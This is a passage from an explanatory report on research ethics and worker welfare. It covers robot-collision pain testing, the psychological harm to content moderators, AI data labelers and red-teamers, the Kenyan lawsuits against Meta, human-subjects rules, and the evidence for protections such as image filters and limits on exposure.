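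Women are also underrepresented. The Korean trials tested only men, in the case of the impact trial because too few women applied. The Mainz group was 57 percent male. Men in Mainz had higher pain thresholds than women, so a limit based on the pooled results protects women less well. Metalworkers there also had higher thresholds than other people. Fraunhofer, however, found no significant difference between industrial workers and other participants, and stopped specifically recruiting industrial workers.

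These gaps will matter more as robots move into homes. Fraunhofer said in Design World's *Collisions with Robots* (2014) that its findings would be valuable for household robots. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots from the industrial standard. Unlike an arm bolted to a workbench, a humanoid robot in a kitchen can fall on someone, and its hands may be level with a small child's face. The people around it also won't have passed a medical examination.

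Ethics committees are unlikely to approve tests that press on toddlers until they feel pain. Tests without volunteers can at least show which speeds are dangerous. In *SkinAxis*, a study of soft robot coverings, researchers swung an arm into a device that imitates a human head. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* examined collisions with service robots and small vehicles. At 3.1 meters per second, a brisk jogging pace, it found that children could suffer skull fractures and neck and chest injuries, with a 5 to 50 percent probability of serious injury. At 1.5 meters per second it found no sign of these injuries, although the tests could not assess damage inside the head.

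## What harm comes to people who rate or provoke harmful AI output, and are they research participants?

People who read abusive text or watch violent footage for a living may never trace the harm to one item, unlike a volunteer who can press a switch to stop a test. Ethicists disagree about whether research ethics covers these workers at all.

### Three jobs

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social network stay online. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Much of what they review is spam, but some of it shows real violence, and the victims may be people they know. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator in Kenya who came across his friends'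 faces a few weeks into the job.

Labelers sort text or images into categories so that a developer can train or test a model. Training a filter for descriptions of torture requires many examples, so a labeler's batch can contain a much higher share of disturbing items than a moderator's queue. Labelers who work with text don't have to see images, however, and no user is waiting for their decision. People who grade a chatbot's replies do the same kind of work on material generated by a model. Other labelers work with recordings of real life. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports on 30 workers in Kenya whose work included training AI on footage from Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses.

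Red-teamers have to produce the harmful material themselves by persuading a model to write or draw it. Some are handpicked experts with plenty of time. Others are crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, or people attending a public event. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdsourced teams usually worked against a time limit. Some people returned repeatedly to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, which weakens the test and is probably bad for the tester too.

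Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming "interactional labor". Red-teamers repeatedly play an attacker, imagine whom the output could hurt, and document it. They may have to use the coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will write racist propaganda. A content moderator can regard a vile post as someone else's doing, but a red-teamer asked for the output and succeeds when it is vile. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. Red-teamers in those interviews and in press accounts described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to threats.

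Pendse and colleagues think that taking part can harm people in ways that watching does not. They point out that American veterans who killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Red-teamers harm nobody, so a closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They became physically stressed even though they knew she wasn't real. Participants who communicated with her only by text also reacted, though less strongly. The experiment measured stress during a session, so it doesn't show whether months of such sessions make people ill. Actors who played depressed patients for medical trainees developed similar symptoms in their own lives, which is some evidence of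 longer effects.

In a study by the AI developer Anthropic that measured wellbeing, red-teamers felt positive about their tasks. This may be because a few sessions of crowdwork are easier to bear than a full-time job.

### How many moderators are distressed?

The best numbers are on moderators. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international entertainment company, using the CORE-10, a ten-question scale that scores psychological distress over the past week from 0 to 40. Thirty-nine moderators (24.4 percent) scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Fifty-four, about a third, scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

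An 80 percent response rate is high for a survey of this kind, but about 40 people didn't answer. The true share of people at the company who were moderately or severely distressed could be anywhere from about 20 percent, if none of those 40 were, to about 40 percent, if all of them were.

Earlier surveys by Spence's group were open to anyone who found them online. In those surveys, 34.6 percent of respondents scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 47.6 percent scored 13 or more. Spence and DeMarco acknowledge that traumatized people may have been keener to respond, and that some respondents may never have been moderators. The lower figures from the company are consistent with this, although the company's moderators were also younger and had spent an average of 21 months in the job, compared with 52 in the online sample. Pendse and colleagues say Spence's group found moderate to severe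 distress in 93.1 percent of 188 moderators. That far higher figure doesn't fit the group's own account of its results and is probably a mistake.

Not all of this distress comes from moderating. In a study of students that Spence and DeMarco use for comparison, 17.2 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, only seven percentage points fewer than at the company. Adults in general scored much better, averaging 4.7 compared with 10.7 for the moderators. Neither group closely matches a young workforce mostly in Asia. A better comparison would be with people in the same offices who do other work for similar pay.

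Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored between 4 and 5 points higher for distress than those who saw it less often. This is consistent with the content causing the distress, but the survey asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed will probably find more of it distressing. Of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support, half said that their wellbeing had improved, though this may be because customer support had been worse for them.

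The survey could also have missed some of the worst harm, because people who had become too ill to work were no longer on the staff. Only a study that follows people over time, including those who leave, can measure that harm. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were also in a resilience program, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the work from those of the program.

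Labelers and red-teamers may fare better or worse than these moderators. Evidence about them comes mostly from interviews, press reports and lawsuits, which can show that some of them suffer but not how many.

### What the claimants report

The largest set of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit. In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) announced a moderation center in Nairobi, run by the outsourcing company Sama. Early in 2023, Sama declared about 260 moderators there redundant, and 185 moderators sued Meta and its contractors. According to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, doctors diagnosed more than 140 people with conditions including PTSD, anxiety and depression, and 81 percent had severe PTSD symptoms. Some also reported drug or alcohol misuse, paranoia or the breakdown of a marriage.

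The 81 percent figure is weak evidence about moderators in general, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. The claimants also had money at stake, and a court would want an independent doctor to examine them. But the number of claimants is large relative to the workforce. If the diagnoses are right and everyone diagnosed was among the 260, at least 43 percent of the staff had severe symptoms. Including people who had left earlier in the total would lower that percentage, but more than 110 people would still have been seriously ill.

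PTSD may be the wrong test of harm for people who work with AI output. For a PTSD diagnosis, the standard American manual requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and it accepts exposure through a screen only if it is part of the person's work. Moderators who view real violence can therefore qualify, but someone who spends months reading fictional torture scenes written by a model arguably can't, however ill they become. A compensation scheme that pays only for PTSD could exclude many raters and red-teamers.

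Some of Sama's other staff labeled text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Four accounts can't establish how common such harm was, but they are evidence that text alone can badly distress people.

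In 2020, Facebook settled a US class action by its moderators for $52 million. About 11,250 people could each receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The average was about $4,600 per person before legal fees. Lawyers in the case estimated that as many as half might qualify for the extra money, but this was a estimate of claims rather than a medical finding. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the work had caused the illnesses.

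The Kenyan claimants want far more, though reports of the total differ. *The Citizen*'s "PTSD, depression and anxiety" puts it at 25.9 billion shillings, or roughly $200 million, including 50 million shillings for each claimant's mental distress. ABC News' "Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court" puts it at $1.6 billion.

### Where the cases stand

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In a 2023 interim ruling, Judge Byram Ongaya called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to the campaign group Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation*. The judge also ordered Meta to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care", according to *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling*.

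Mediation collapsed in October 2023, when the moderators rejected the offer from Meta's side as too low. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, one participant accuses Meta and Sama of violating court orders to keep paying salaries. But in December 2023 a judge found that Meta had not deliberately defied the court, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023).

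In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let the 185 moderators' case go ahead, along with an earlier one by Daniel Motaung, a former moderator who says that the company exploited its workers and damaged their mental health. Rulings in both cases were due on February 12, 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). One of the claimants said the delay was adding to the psychological harm. The 30 workers in Muthoni's report filed a separate suit later in 2026, for 3.6 billion shillings. This suit may matter more for AI testing than the older cases because it also concerns training data. In November, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

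Spain has gone further in recognizing the injury. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court's ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital have also published a case of PTSD in a moderator (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*). But this recognition hasn't protected jobs there. In 2025 the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona after losing its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the package, but a smaller one, FIST, sued Telus and Meta in September 2026, alleging retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), more than half of those laid off had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

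Content moderators and AI data labelers have often organized together. In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked for Meta, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and OpenAI formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* describes as Africa's first union of content moderators. In April 2025, unions from several countries launched a global alliance of moderators' unions in Nairobi. Unions can bargain over workloads and pay, which a research ethics board can't, but they have less power over a client that can move its contract to another firm or country.

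### About the worker, or only from the worker?

None of these workers had an ethics board to protect them, and most would probably not have been entitled to one under American research rules. The Common Rule protects people "about whom" a researcher obtains information, and boards interpret those words differently. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count as research on people, because the questions concern menus. Loyola University's guidance covers nearly any project that interacts with people and publishes the data. Researchers have mostly avoided the issue. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned approval or exemption by an ethics board, according to a count cited in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton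 and London, 2022).

Kaushik and colleagues prefer the narrower interpretation. Suppose a researcher labels 500 chatbot replies as cruel or harmless, then pays a crowdworker to label another 500. They argue that because the task is the same, either both people are human subjects or neither is, and nobody would say that the researcher was self-experimenting. The labels come from the two people but are about the replies, and the researcher uses them to build a tool, not as evidence about human beings. The crowdworker is therefore best seen as an extra member of the research team. If supplying information were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

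Kaushik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to red-teaming. In a study by Xu and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, which the researchers used to train safer models. Kaushik and colleagues accept that this is less benign than ordinary labeling but still think the workers may not have been human subjects.

This is a reasonable interpretation of the regulation, but the two people in the example are in different positions even though they do the same task. The researcher chose the project, knows what is in the batch and can stop for the day without asking anyone. Kaushik and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that an employee and a contractor may have different rights while doing identical work, and that both are still working. That seems correct as a classification. But the classification matters mainly because it decides who gets independent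 review, and the crowdworker needs that review more than the researcher does.

A narrower rule could also avoid the absurd result by requiring review when researchers pay people outside their team to do a task likely to harm them, whatever the data are about. It would cover someone who grades sexual threats, but not a laboratory assistant or someone who marks the verbs in a sentence.

### When researchers record the rater's own reaction

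The distinction becomes harder to apply when researchers keep more than the labels. Suppose a rater grades a chatbot's threats from 1 to 5.

- The researchers compare the rater's grades with other people's and discard careless work. They are using information about the rater, but only to clean the data, so the rater probably isn't a human subject.
- They study whether women grade threats as more serious than men do. The rater's disagreement with others is now the finding, so the rater is a human subject.
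- A manager asks the rater every Friday about sleep and mood in order to adjust the next week's work. This is workplace health monitoring.
- The researchers compare the Friday answers of two groups of raters and publish the result. The rater is a human subject again.

The threats may be equally upsetting in all four cases, and in a project where nobody asks raters about their sleep. On the narrow interpretation, a team needs review if it studies its raters' distress but not if it ignores it. This gives researchers a small but perverse reason not to find out whether they are hurting people. Kaushik and colleagues could reply that workplace rules should require monitoring in every case, and that a review board needs to be involved only if someone wants to use the raters' answers for research. But that works only where such rules exist and someone enforces them.

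Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers can also avoid review by dividing the work. One team collects the ratings, gives each rater an anonymous number and publishes the dataset. Another team, which has never dealt with the raters, then analyzes who disagreed with whom. Neither study may need board review, although a single study that did both would. In a similar case, researchers took published questions and answers written by crowdworkers and trained models to tell which worker had written which text. With red-teaming data, the same kind of analysis could reveal which workers were especially good at particular kinds of abuse.

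Kaushik and colleagues propose changing the Common Rule to treat releasing such data the same as analyzing them. A team that planned to release its data would then need approval before collecting them. One team could still keep its data private and split the work into two protocols. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also want review boards to consider related studies together. That may be difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of a question only after they have the data.

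McKee defines participants more broadly, as people who "provide or contribute information" to researchers, which avoids most of the dispute over the word "about". He thinks recent incidents in crowdsourcing are a strong reason to include crowdworkers. He argues from the protection they would gain, which is a better reason to change the rule than to reinterpret it.

### An employment contract as consent

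A worker who isn't a human subject has still agreed to do the work, usually by signing an employment contract or accepting a company's terms. The table compares what each group can typically expect in the United States.

| | Research participant under the Common Rule | Employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Foreseeable risks, before agreeing | Some duties to warn of hazards, but no research consent form | Mostly what the contract or task description includes |
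| Stopping | At any time without penalty | Possible loss of the shift or the job | Loss of pay for unfinished work, and perhaps of future work |
| Confidentiality | Researchers protect the participant's information | The worker protects the company's information | The worker protects the company's information |
| Independent review | A board, before the study starts, unless exempt | Normally none in advance | Normally none |
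| Care after an injury | Only what the researchers promise | Workers' compensation, often restricted for psychological injury | Usually none |

One serious argument is that the employment contract is sufficient consent. Adults accept dangerous jobs for money, and a moderator who returns for a second month knows the work far better than any volunteer who has read a two-page form. An employee may also be better off after an injury than a research participant.

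But the agreement comes at the start, when the worker may know very little about the job. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Motaung says the advertisements for his job, which paid about $2.20 an hour, did not warn of the extreme material he would have to review. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". If he is right, nobody asked him to accept the main risk of the job before he took it. By the time a worker discovers that risk, leaving may be too difficult. Some of the Nairobi moderators were migrants who, according to one report, would have had to leave Kenya if they lost their jobs, so staying in the job would be weak evidence of consent.

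Like employees, research participants have no right to an uninterrupted income if they stop. Someone who leaves a study after two of ten sessions may receive only a fifth of the fee. But an employee stands to lose more, because they may need the money for rent, while a volunteer loses some extra income. An employer could narrow this gap by letting people move to other work at the same pay without having to prove that they are ill.

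It is also hard to consent to one item at a time, because a rater doesn't know what the next reply contains until it is too late to refuse it. In the robot study at Magdeburg, by contrast, the volunteer in effect agreed again at every turn of the crank. Red-teamers have a little more control than raters because they choose the prompt, but the model may produce something worse than they expected.

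Confidentiality agreements make these problems harder to discover. Confidentiality in research mainly protects the participant, but in moderation and red-teaming it mainly protects the company, which has good reason to keep a working attack on its model secret. Pendse and colleagues observe that such agreements may not cover a worker's emotions, so red-teamers at different companies could perhaps discuss how the job affects them. Few contractors will want to risk a legal dispute over that interpretation. An agreement should state plainly that the worker may describe the material and its effects to a doctor, a therapist, a union or a regulator.

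Care after the job ends is weak under both systems. The journalist Justus Kiprono reports a claim that Meta gave the Nairobi moderators medical cover of only 50,000 shillings, a little under $400. That would not pay for much treatment for severe PTSD, and an illness that appeared after the contract ended might not be covered.

### Workplace safety or research ethics?

Pendse and colleagues want companies to treat red-teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety. Hospitals give nurses protective equipment, and fire departments do the same for firefighters, because employers are responsible for the hazards of the job. On this view, companies should give psychological support to people whose job is to provoke abuse for the same reason. Kaushik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the legal side and would use employment and workplace safety rules to protect workers who aren't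 human subjects.

One advantage of this approach is that it covers moderators, labelers and red-teamers alike, whether or not anyone publishes a paper. The duty also lasts as long as the job, whereas an ethics board mainly judges a plan. And the employer controls the conditions that matter most, such as how many hours people spend on the worst material.

One objection to relying on workplace safety law is that it is weakest for people who rate or provoke harmful AI output. Contractors do much of this work, often in another country, and claims for psychological injury are met with suspicion in many compensation systems. Pendse and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They point to the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, which by their account killed hundreds of garment workers in New York and built public support for safety laws. They doubt that red-teaming will ever produce such a visible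 disaster, because people rarely talk openly about mental illness and these workers risk their livelihoods if they do.

Workplace law also generally requires employers to make a job reasonably safe, but seldom requires them to show that anyone needs to do it. If a developer wants five people to grade each of 5,000 threats, a research board could ask whether two would be enough, or whether the developer already has enough examples from its last model. Reducing exposure this way could prevent more distress than a counselor can treat afterward.

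Even so, calling every crowdworker a human subject would do little for the people in Nairobi, because a company that pays for its own labeling would remain outside the Common Rule however broadly regulators defined "about". The wider definition is worth having for the people who rate abusive text for American universities. For everyone else, it matters more whether the company that orders the work is legally responsible for the workers. Meta has been disputing that responsibility in the Kenyan courts since 2023.

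## Which protections for moderators, annotators and red-teamers work?

Researchers have run experiments on only two of the usual protections for moderators, annotators and red-teamers: image filters and content warnings. For the rest, employers have to rely on surveys, experience from other professions, or untested advice.

| Protection | Outcome data | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring and grayscale | Experiments, over short periods | Moderators, crowdworkers, journalists |
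| Content warnings | Experiments, over short periods | Mostly people who don't view such material for a living |
| Counseling and talking to colleagues | Correlations from surveys | Moderators |
| Limits on daily exposure | A correlation between frequency and distress | Moderators |
| Screening before hiring | Indirect | Soldiers |
| Rotation | None, only recommended | |
| Opt-outs by topic | None, only recommended | |
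| Leaving a role | None for red-teamers, only recommended | |

### Blurring, grayscale and sound

A moderator can often judge an image without seeing every detail, so filters aim to hide what upsets people while leaving enough visible to make a decision. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) described a plan to test this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website, by mixing blurred and unblurred adult images with harmless ones. Two years later, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease reported testing six designs there. Interactive blurring, which lets workers reveal an image as needed, reduced the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate.

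In 2019 two Google researchers, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan, tested simpler filters on people doing real review work and measured their mood before and after. Turning images gray helped, but reviewers found a full blur hard to work with. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) also objects that moderators often can't tell what a blurred image depicts. Moderators who have to remove the blur to decide still see the full image a few seconds later.

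*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that redrew the photograph as a sketch reduced negative feelings by about 30 percent, and 104 people could still interpret the image. Blurring only part of the image reduced negative feelings by about 26 percent, and 103 people could interpret it, mainly from the parts left clear. A painting effect was also promising but could itself cause some unease.

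A colored-drawing filter reduced negative feelings by only 18 percent, but the original image had scored just 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Since 1 is the lowest possible score, the largest possible reduction was 37.5 percent, if the percentages come from the raw scores. The ranking of the filters therefore depends partly on the images the researchers chose.

These experiments measured how people felt during or soon after viewing, so they can't show whether filters prevent illness over a year of work. The benefit could also disappear if the company uses the filter to get more work done. For example, if a filter lowers the distress from each image by a quarter and a manager then raises the quota by a third, the day's total distress is unchanged, assuming distress adds up across images.

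Moderators have worked out some protections for themselves. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which moderators described shrinking images and muting videos, because sound made the material much more upsetting. Muting costs nothing and an employer could make it the default, but it's no use to a red-teamer who is testing a voice assistant. Image filters don't help someone grading a chatbot's threats, who has to read them.

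### Content warnings and opt-outs

Content warnings are meant to let people prepare for upsetting material or avoid it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2022) combined the results of 12 reports. Warnings had no meaningful effect on how people felt about the material or whether they avoided it, according to a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian mental health website. They did increase distress before people saw the material. Bridgland and colleagues recommend against using warnings as a mental health tool.

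One possible reason people don't use warnings to avoid the material is a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the warning makes it more tempting (Medical Xpress, 2023). A moderator who has already seen thousands of such items is probably less curious. But moderators often can't decline the next item, in which case a warning on every item may just add some dread.

Warnings also let people decide whether to take on the work, a use that these experiments don't address. A job advertisement that mentions graphic violence, for example, lets people apply elsewhere. This is useful even if the warning doesn't make the material less distressing. Employers should therefore warn people before they sign a contract and before each new kind of work, while they can still choose a different task.

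Topic opt-outs let workers decline a whole category of material in advance. For example, someone who has lost a brother to suicide can ask never to review self-harm. Anthropic let its red-teamers choose their own topics and advised them to avoid any likely to distress them. They mostly felt positive about the task, but there was no comparison group without the choice, so it's impossible to tell how much it helped.

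In research on warnings, viewers seldom turned away even when they lost nothing by it, and a contractor who opts out may lose pay or look weak. This is a reason not to rely on people opting out in the moment. It would be better to ask everyone at the start which topics to leave out, without asking why, and to pay them the same whatever they choose. The employer also needs enough staff to cover the topics people decline. If ten people share a queue equally and four decline one topic, the other six each see two-thirds more of it.

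Bridgland has also been studying whether training people to manage their emotions would make warnings more useful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* describes this as a subject for further research, so employers shouldn't treat such training as an established remedy.

### Limits on exposure

Pendse and colleagues compare traumatic material to radiation, in that the harm depends on the dose, a comparison they take from journalists who work with violent footage. A review they cite recommends keeping exposure as low as possible. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily were more distressed than those who saw it less often. However, no trial has compared daily limits, and nobody knows what a safe dose would be.

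Whether a limit on each person's viewing time reduces total harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. Suppose a company has ten hours of violent footage to review each day. Two people can watch five hours each, or ten people can watch one hour each.

- If harm is proportional to hours, the total is the same either way, but spread more thinly.
- If nobody suffers below two hours a day, the second arrangement prevents all of it.
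- If the first hour is the worst because people then become desensitized, the second arrangement causes more harm in total.

Pendse and colleagues report that moderators do seem to become desensitized over time. That isn't obviously healthy, and the training they describe tries to preserve moderators' normal emotional reactions outside work. Even so, a limit on each person's exposure can be justified on grounds of fairness, because it is probably better for ten people to have a bad evening than for two to become seriously ill.

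A limit on hours can fail if the quota stays the same, because people then have to look at the same number of items in less time. The employer should also cap the number of distressing items, which is possible only if a person or a program sorts the queue first.

Journalists use a written list of their own signs of stress to decide when to stop. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers watch for changes in behavior, such as drinking more; changes in emotions, such as crying easily; doubts about whether the work matters; and physical signs, such as poor sleep. This is sensible advice for people who are free to stop work when they notice the signs. But a contractor who is paid by the task has a reason to ignore them, and a person who is becoming ill may not notice them, so self-monitoring shouldn't replace a fixed limit on exposure.

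### Rotation

Rotating workers to spam or bug reports for half the week reduces the amount of harmful material they see, while rotating them from hate speech to self-harm content changes the kind of material but leaves the amount about the same.

Pendse and colleagues suggest assigning red-teamers to varied projects. The argument comes from social work, where researchers studying compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by one's job, advised managers to give each social worker a mixed caseload so that people use all their skills and feel that they achieve something. Variety might well make red-teaming less dispiriting, but learning a new kind of abuse every month may also make it harder to get used to any of them. An employer that wants to protect red-teamers, and not only keep them interested, should rotate them into harmless work.

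### Screening before hiring

Crash and robot researchers examine volunteers and exclude anyone with, say, a damaged neck. Employers can't reliably do the same for applicants whose mental health is likely to be harmed, because tests are poor at predicting who will become ill. Roberto Rona and colleagues followed British service members who had filled in a mental health questionnaire before the 2003 Iraq war. They concluded in 2006 that screening would not have reduced later illness.

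Even a moderately good screening test would turn away many people who would have been fine. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 250 of them would become seriously distressed, roughly the share that Spence and DeMarco found. A test that flags 60 percent of those 250 and 30 percent of the others rejects 375 people. Of these, 150 would have become distressed and 225 would not. Among the 625 hired, 100 still become distressed, which is 16 percent instead of 25 percent.

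Screening can also be unfair. Applicants who need the job will hide their history, and those who disclose it may lose work they could have done well. American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a conditional job offer. Red teams want people who have experienced abuse or discrimination, because they notice harms that others miss, and screening could exclude those people. A realistic preview of the work, followed by a paid trial period that either side can end, would let applicants decide for themselves whether the job suits them.

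### Counseling and colleagues

Spence's group surveyed moderators about the support they had. According to Pendse and colleagues, moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employer offered mental health services. Using those services was not significantly associated with lower distress.

Counseling may help even if a survey finds no difference between people who used it and people who didn't. People usually see a counselor because they feel bad, so those who use the service start out worse, and counseling may bring them back to the average. The good result for colleagues may overstate their benefit, because people who are depressed often withdraw and talk to others less. An employer that offers services may also have better managers and lower quotas.

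An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A contractor with offices in several cities could introduce a counseling program at a random half of its offices and at the rest six months later.

Many moderators avoid the counselors they are offered. Some don't want to go over the material again, and some are afraid of traumatizing the counselor. Others suspect what they reveal will get back to their employer. An employer can address this concern by hiring an outside provider that never reports on individuals, and by stating this in writing. For people who don't want to describe what they saw, Pendse and colleagues suggest journaling or behavioral exercises. They also suggest paying current and former content moderators to act as peer supporters, and employing someone who knows red-teaming well to notice when people are struggling. These proposals respond to complaints moderators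 have made, but nobody has measured their effect on red-teamers.

Contract work makes these protections harder to provide. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator who had overcome the reluctance that keeps others from seeking care, but whose insurance was inadequate. She couldn't afford an appointment with her psychiatrist and asked the company's permanent staff for help paying.

### Leaving a role

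One proposal for protecting red-teamers is to borrow two practices from actors, de-roling and debriefing. Actors who play violent or traumatized people sometimes have nightmares about the character's experiences or mistake the character's thoughts for their own. To prevent this, some use a de-roling routine to remind themselves who they are outside the role. They may also debrief by talking with others about how it felt to play the character.

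Pendse and colleagues adapt practices from acting and journalism for red-teamers. One de-roling technique is to imagine the character as a separate person, even a friend. A red-teamer may not want to befriend a white supremacist but can still think of the attacker as someone else. Actors also benefit from leaving the stage for another room. A red-teamer at home could use a separate computer profile, alias and chat program for attacks, and close them all at the end. Some journalists have a ritual before they open violent footage, such as imagining putting on a raincoat or sitting behind bulletproof glass.

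In a debriefing, red-teamers would discuss which attacks worked and how it felt to succeed. Some complain that being good at the job makes them think badly of themselves, and hearing that others feel the same may show them that the feeling comes from the work. Pendse and colleagues imagine a professional body, modeled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that could bargain for a minimum amount of paid debriefing time.

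Nobody has tested any of these techniques on red-teamers, and the case for them rests only on an analogy with actors. Red-teamers invent the abuse themselves, whereas actors follow someone else's script. De-roling is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so employers can reasonably offer it now.

Debriefing needs more caution. A Cochrane review led by Suzanna Rose found no evidence that a similar practice, a single session of going over the event, prevented PTSD in people who had just been through accidents or assaults. In one trial, those who had the session did worse a year later. Regular conversation among colleagues differs from this, but attendance should be voluntary and nobody should have to retell the worst material.

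A company could easily run a trial that randomly assigns half its red-teamers to ten minutes of de-roling after each session and compares the two groups' sleep and mood over three months. If the company planned to publish the results, the red-teamers would become human subjects, and an ethics board could review both the trial and the red-teaming itself.

Pendse and colleagues also want managers to tell red-teamers which safety features resulted from their attacks. Moderators felt best about their work when they learned they had helped save someone, but they seldom found out. Training could present red-teaming as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of possible victims. A sense of purpose may help people cope, but it can also lead them to put up with too much, a problem familiar to nurses and aid workers.

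### What trauma surveys can and can't show

The evidence is mostly reassuring for ethics boards, which have long worried that questions about rape, abuse or combat would harm the people who answer them. In 2015 Anna Jaffe and colleagues combined 70 samples with nearly 74,000 participants and found that such research causes some immediate distress, but not extreme distress. Participants generally found it a positive experience and didn't regret taking part.

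Someone planning a study in which volunteers rate abusive text for an hour could fairly cite this result, but the situations differ. Survey participants answer questions about their own past, and many value the chance to talk about it. Raters read new material about strangers and don't get to talk about their own experiences. Survey participants can also skip questions, and people who expect to find the subject unbearable can decline to take part.

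The result is much weaker evidence about daily work, because a very small risk can add up. If each upsetting question or passage had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing lasting harm, a survey with 50 such questions would harm about 1 person in 2,000, too few for most studies to detect. Someone who read 200 such passages a day for 220 days would read 44,000 in a year, and their chance of lasting harm over that year would be 1 − 0.99999^44,000, or about 36 percent.

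With repeated exposure, some people get used to the material and others are worn down by it, and a study of one session can't distinguish these cases. The same difficulty arose with the bruises in the Mainz robot tests, which were rare per measurement but affected one volunteer in ten. A review board that approves a one-hour rating study as low risk therefore hasn't shown that the same task is safe as a full-time job.

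### Published guidance

For researchers, the most directly relevant guidance is a 2022 paper by Hannah Rose Kirk, Abeba Birhane, Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski on handling and presenting harmful text. They ask researchers to identify what kind of harm the text may do and whom it may affect, from the people it misrepresents to those who handle it. They also distinguish harmful text that a project seeks out from harmful text it comes across by accident. The second kind is easy to overlook. A team that studies hate speech expects its annotators to be upset and may plan for it, but a team that labels ordinary web pages can expose people to the same abuse without warning or support.

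The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofit groups, advises companies that buy data work to pay at least a local living wage, give clear instructions, test the task on a small scale first and give workers a way to raise problems. This advice is not specifically about trauma, but a small trial could reveal that a task is upsetting before many people have started it. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI's own account of external red-teaming mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

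In 2025 the new global alliance of moderators' unions published more demanding protocols, which call for limits on exposure, an end to unrealistic quotas and mental health support that continues after people leave. Continued support makes sense because the harm sometimes appears months after the work. Like the other documents, the protocols are binding only if a company or a contract adopts them.

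The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets binding rules for the software that manages workers, but not for the content they have to read. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It requires platforms that manage people by software to assess that software's risks to workers' health, including psychological risks, and forbids systems that put undue pressure on workers. This could help a crowdworker whose software sets an impossible pace. The protections apply only to platform workers with an employment relationship, so many freelance raters will fall outside them.

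### Testing for illegal material in the UK

Some AI testing raises a further problem because the output is illegal. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make or possess child abuse imagery, including AI-generated images, so a developer that directly tested whether its model could produce them would risk prosecution. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods.

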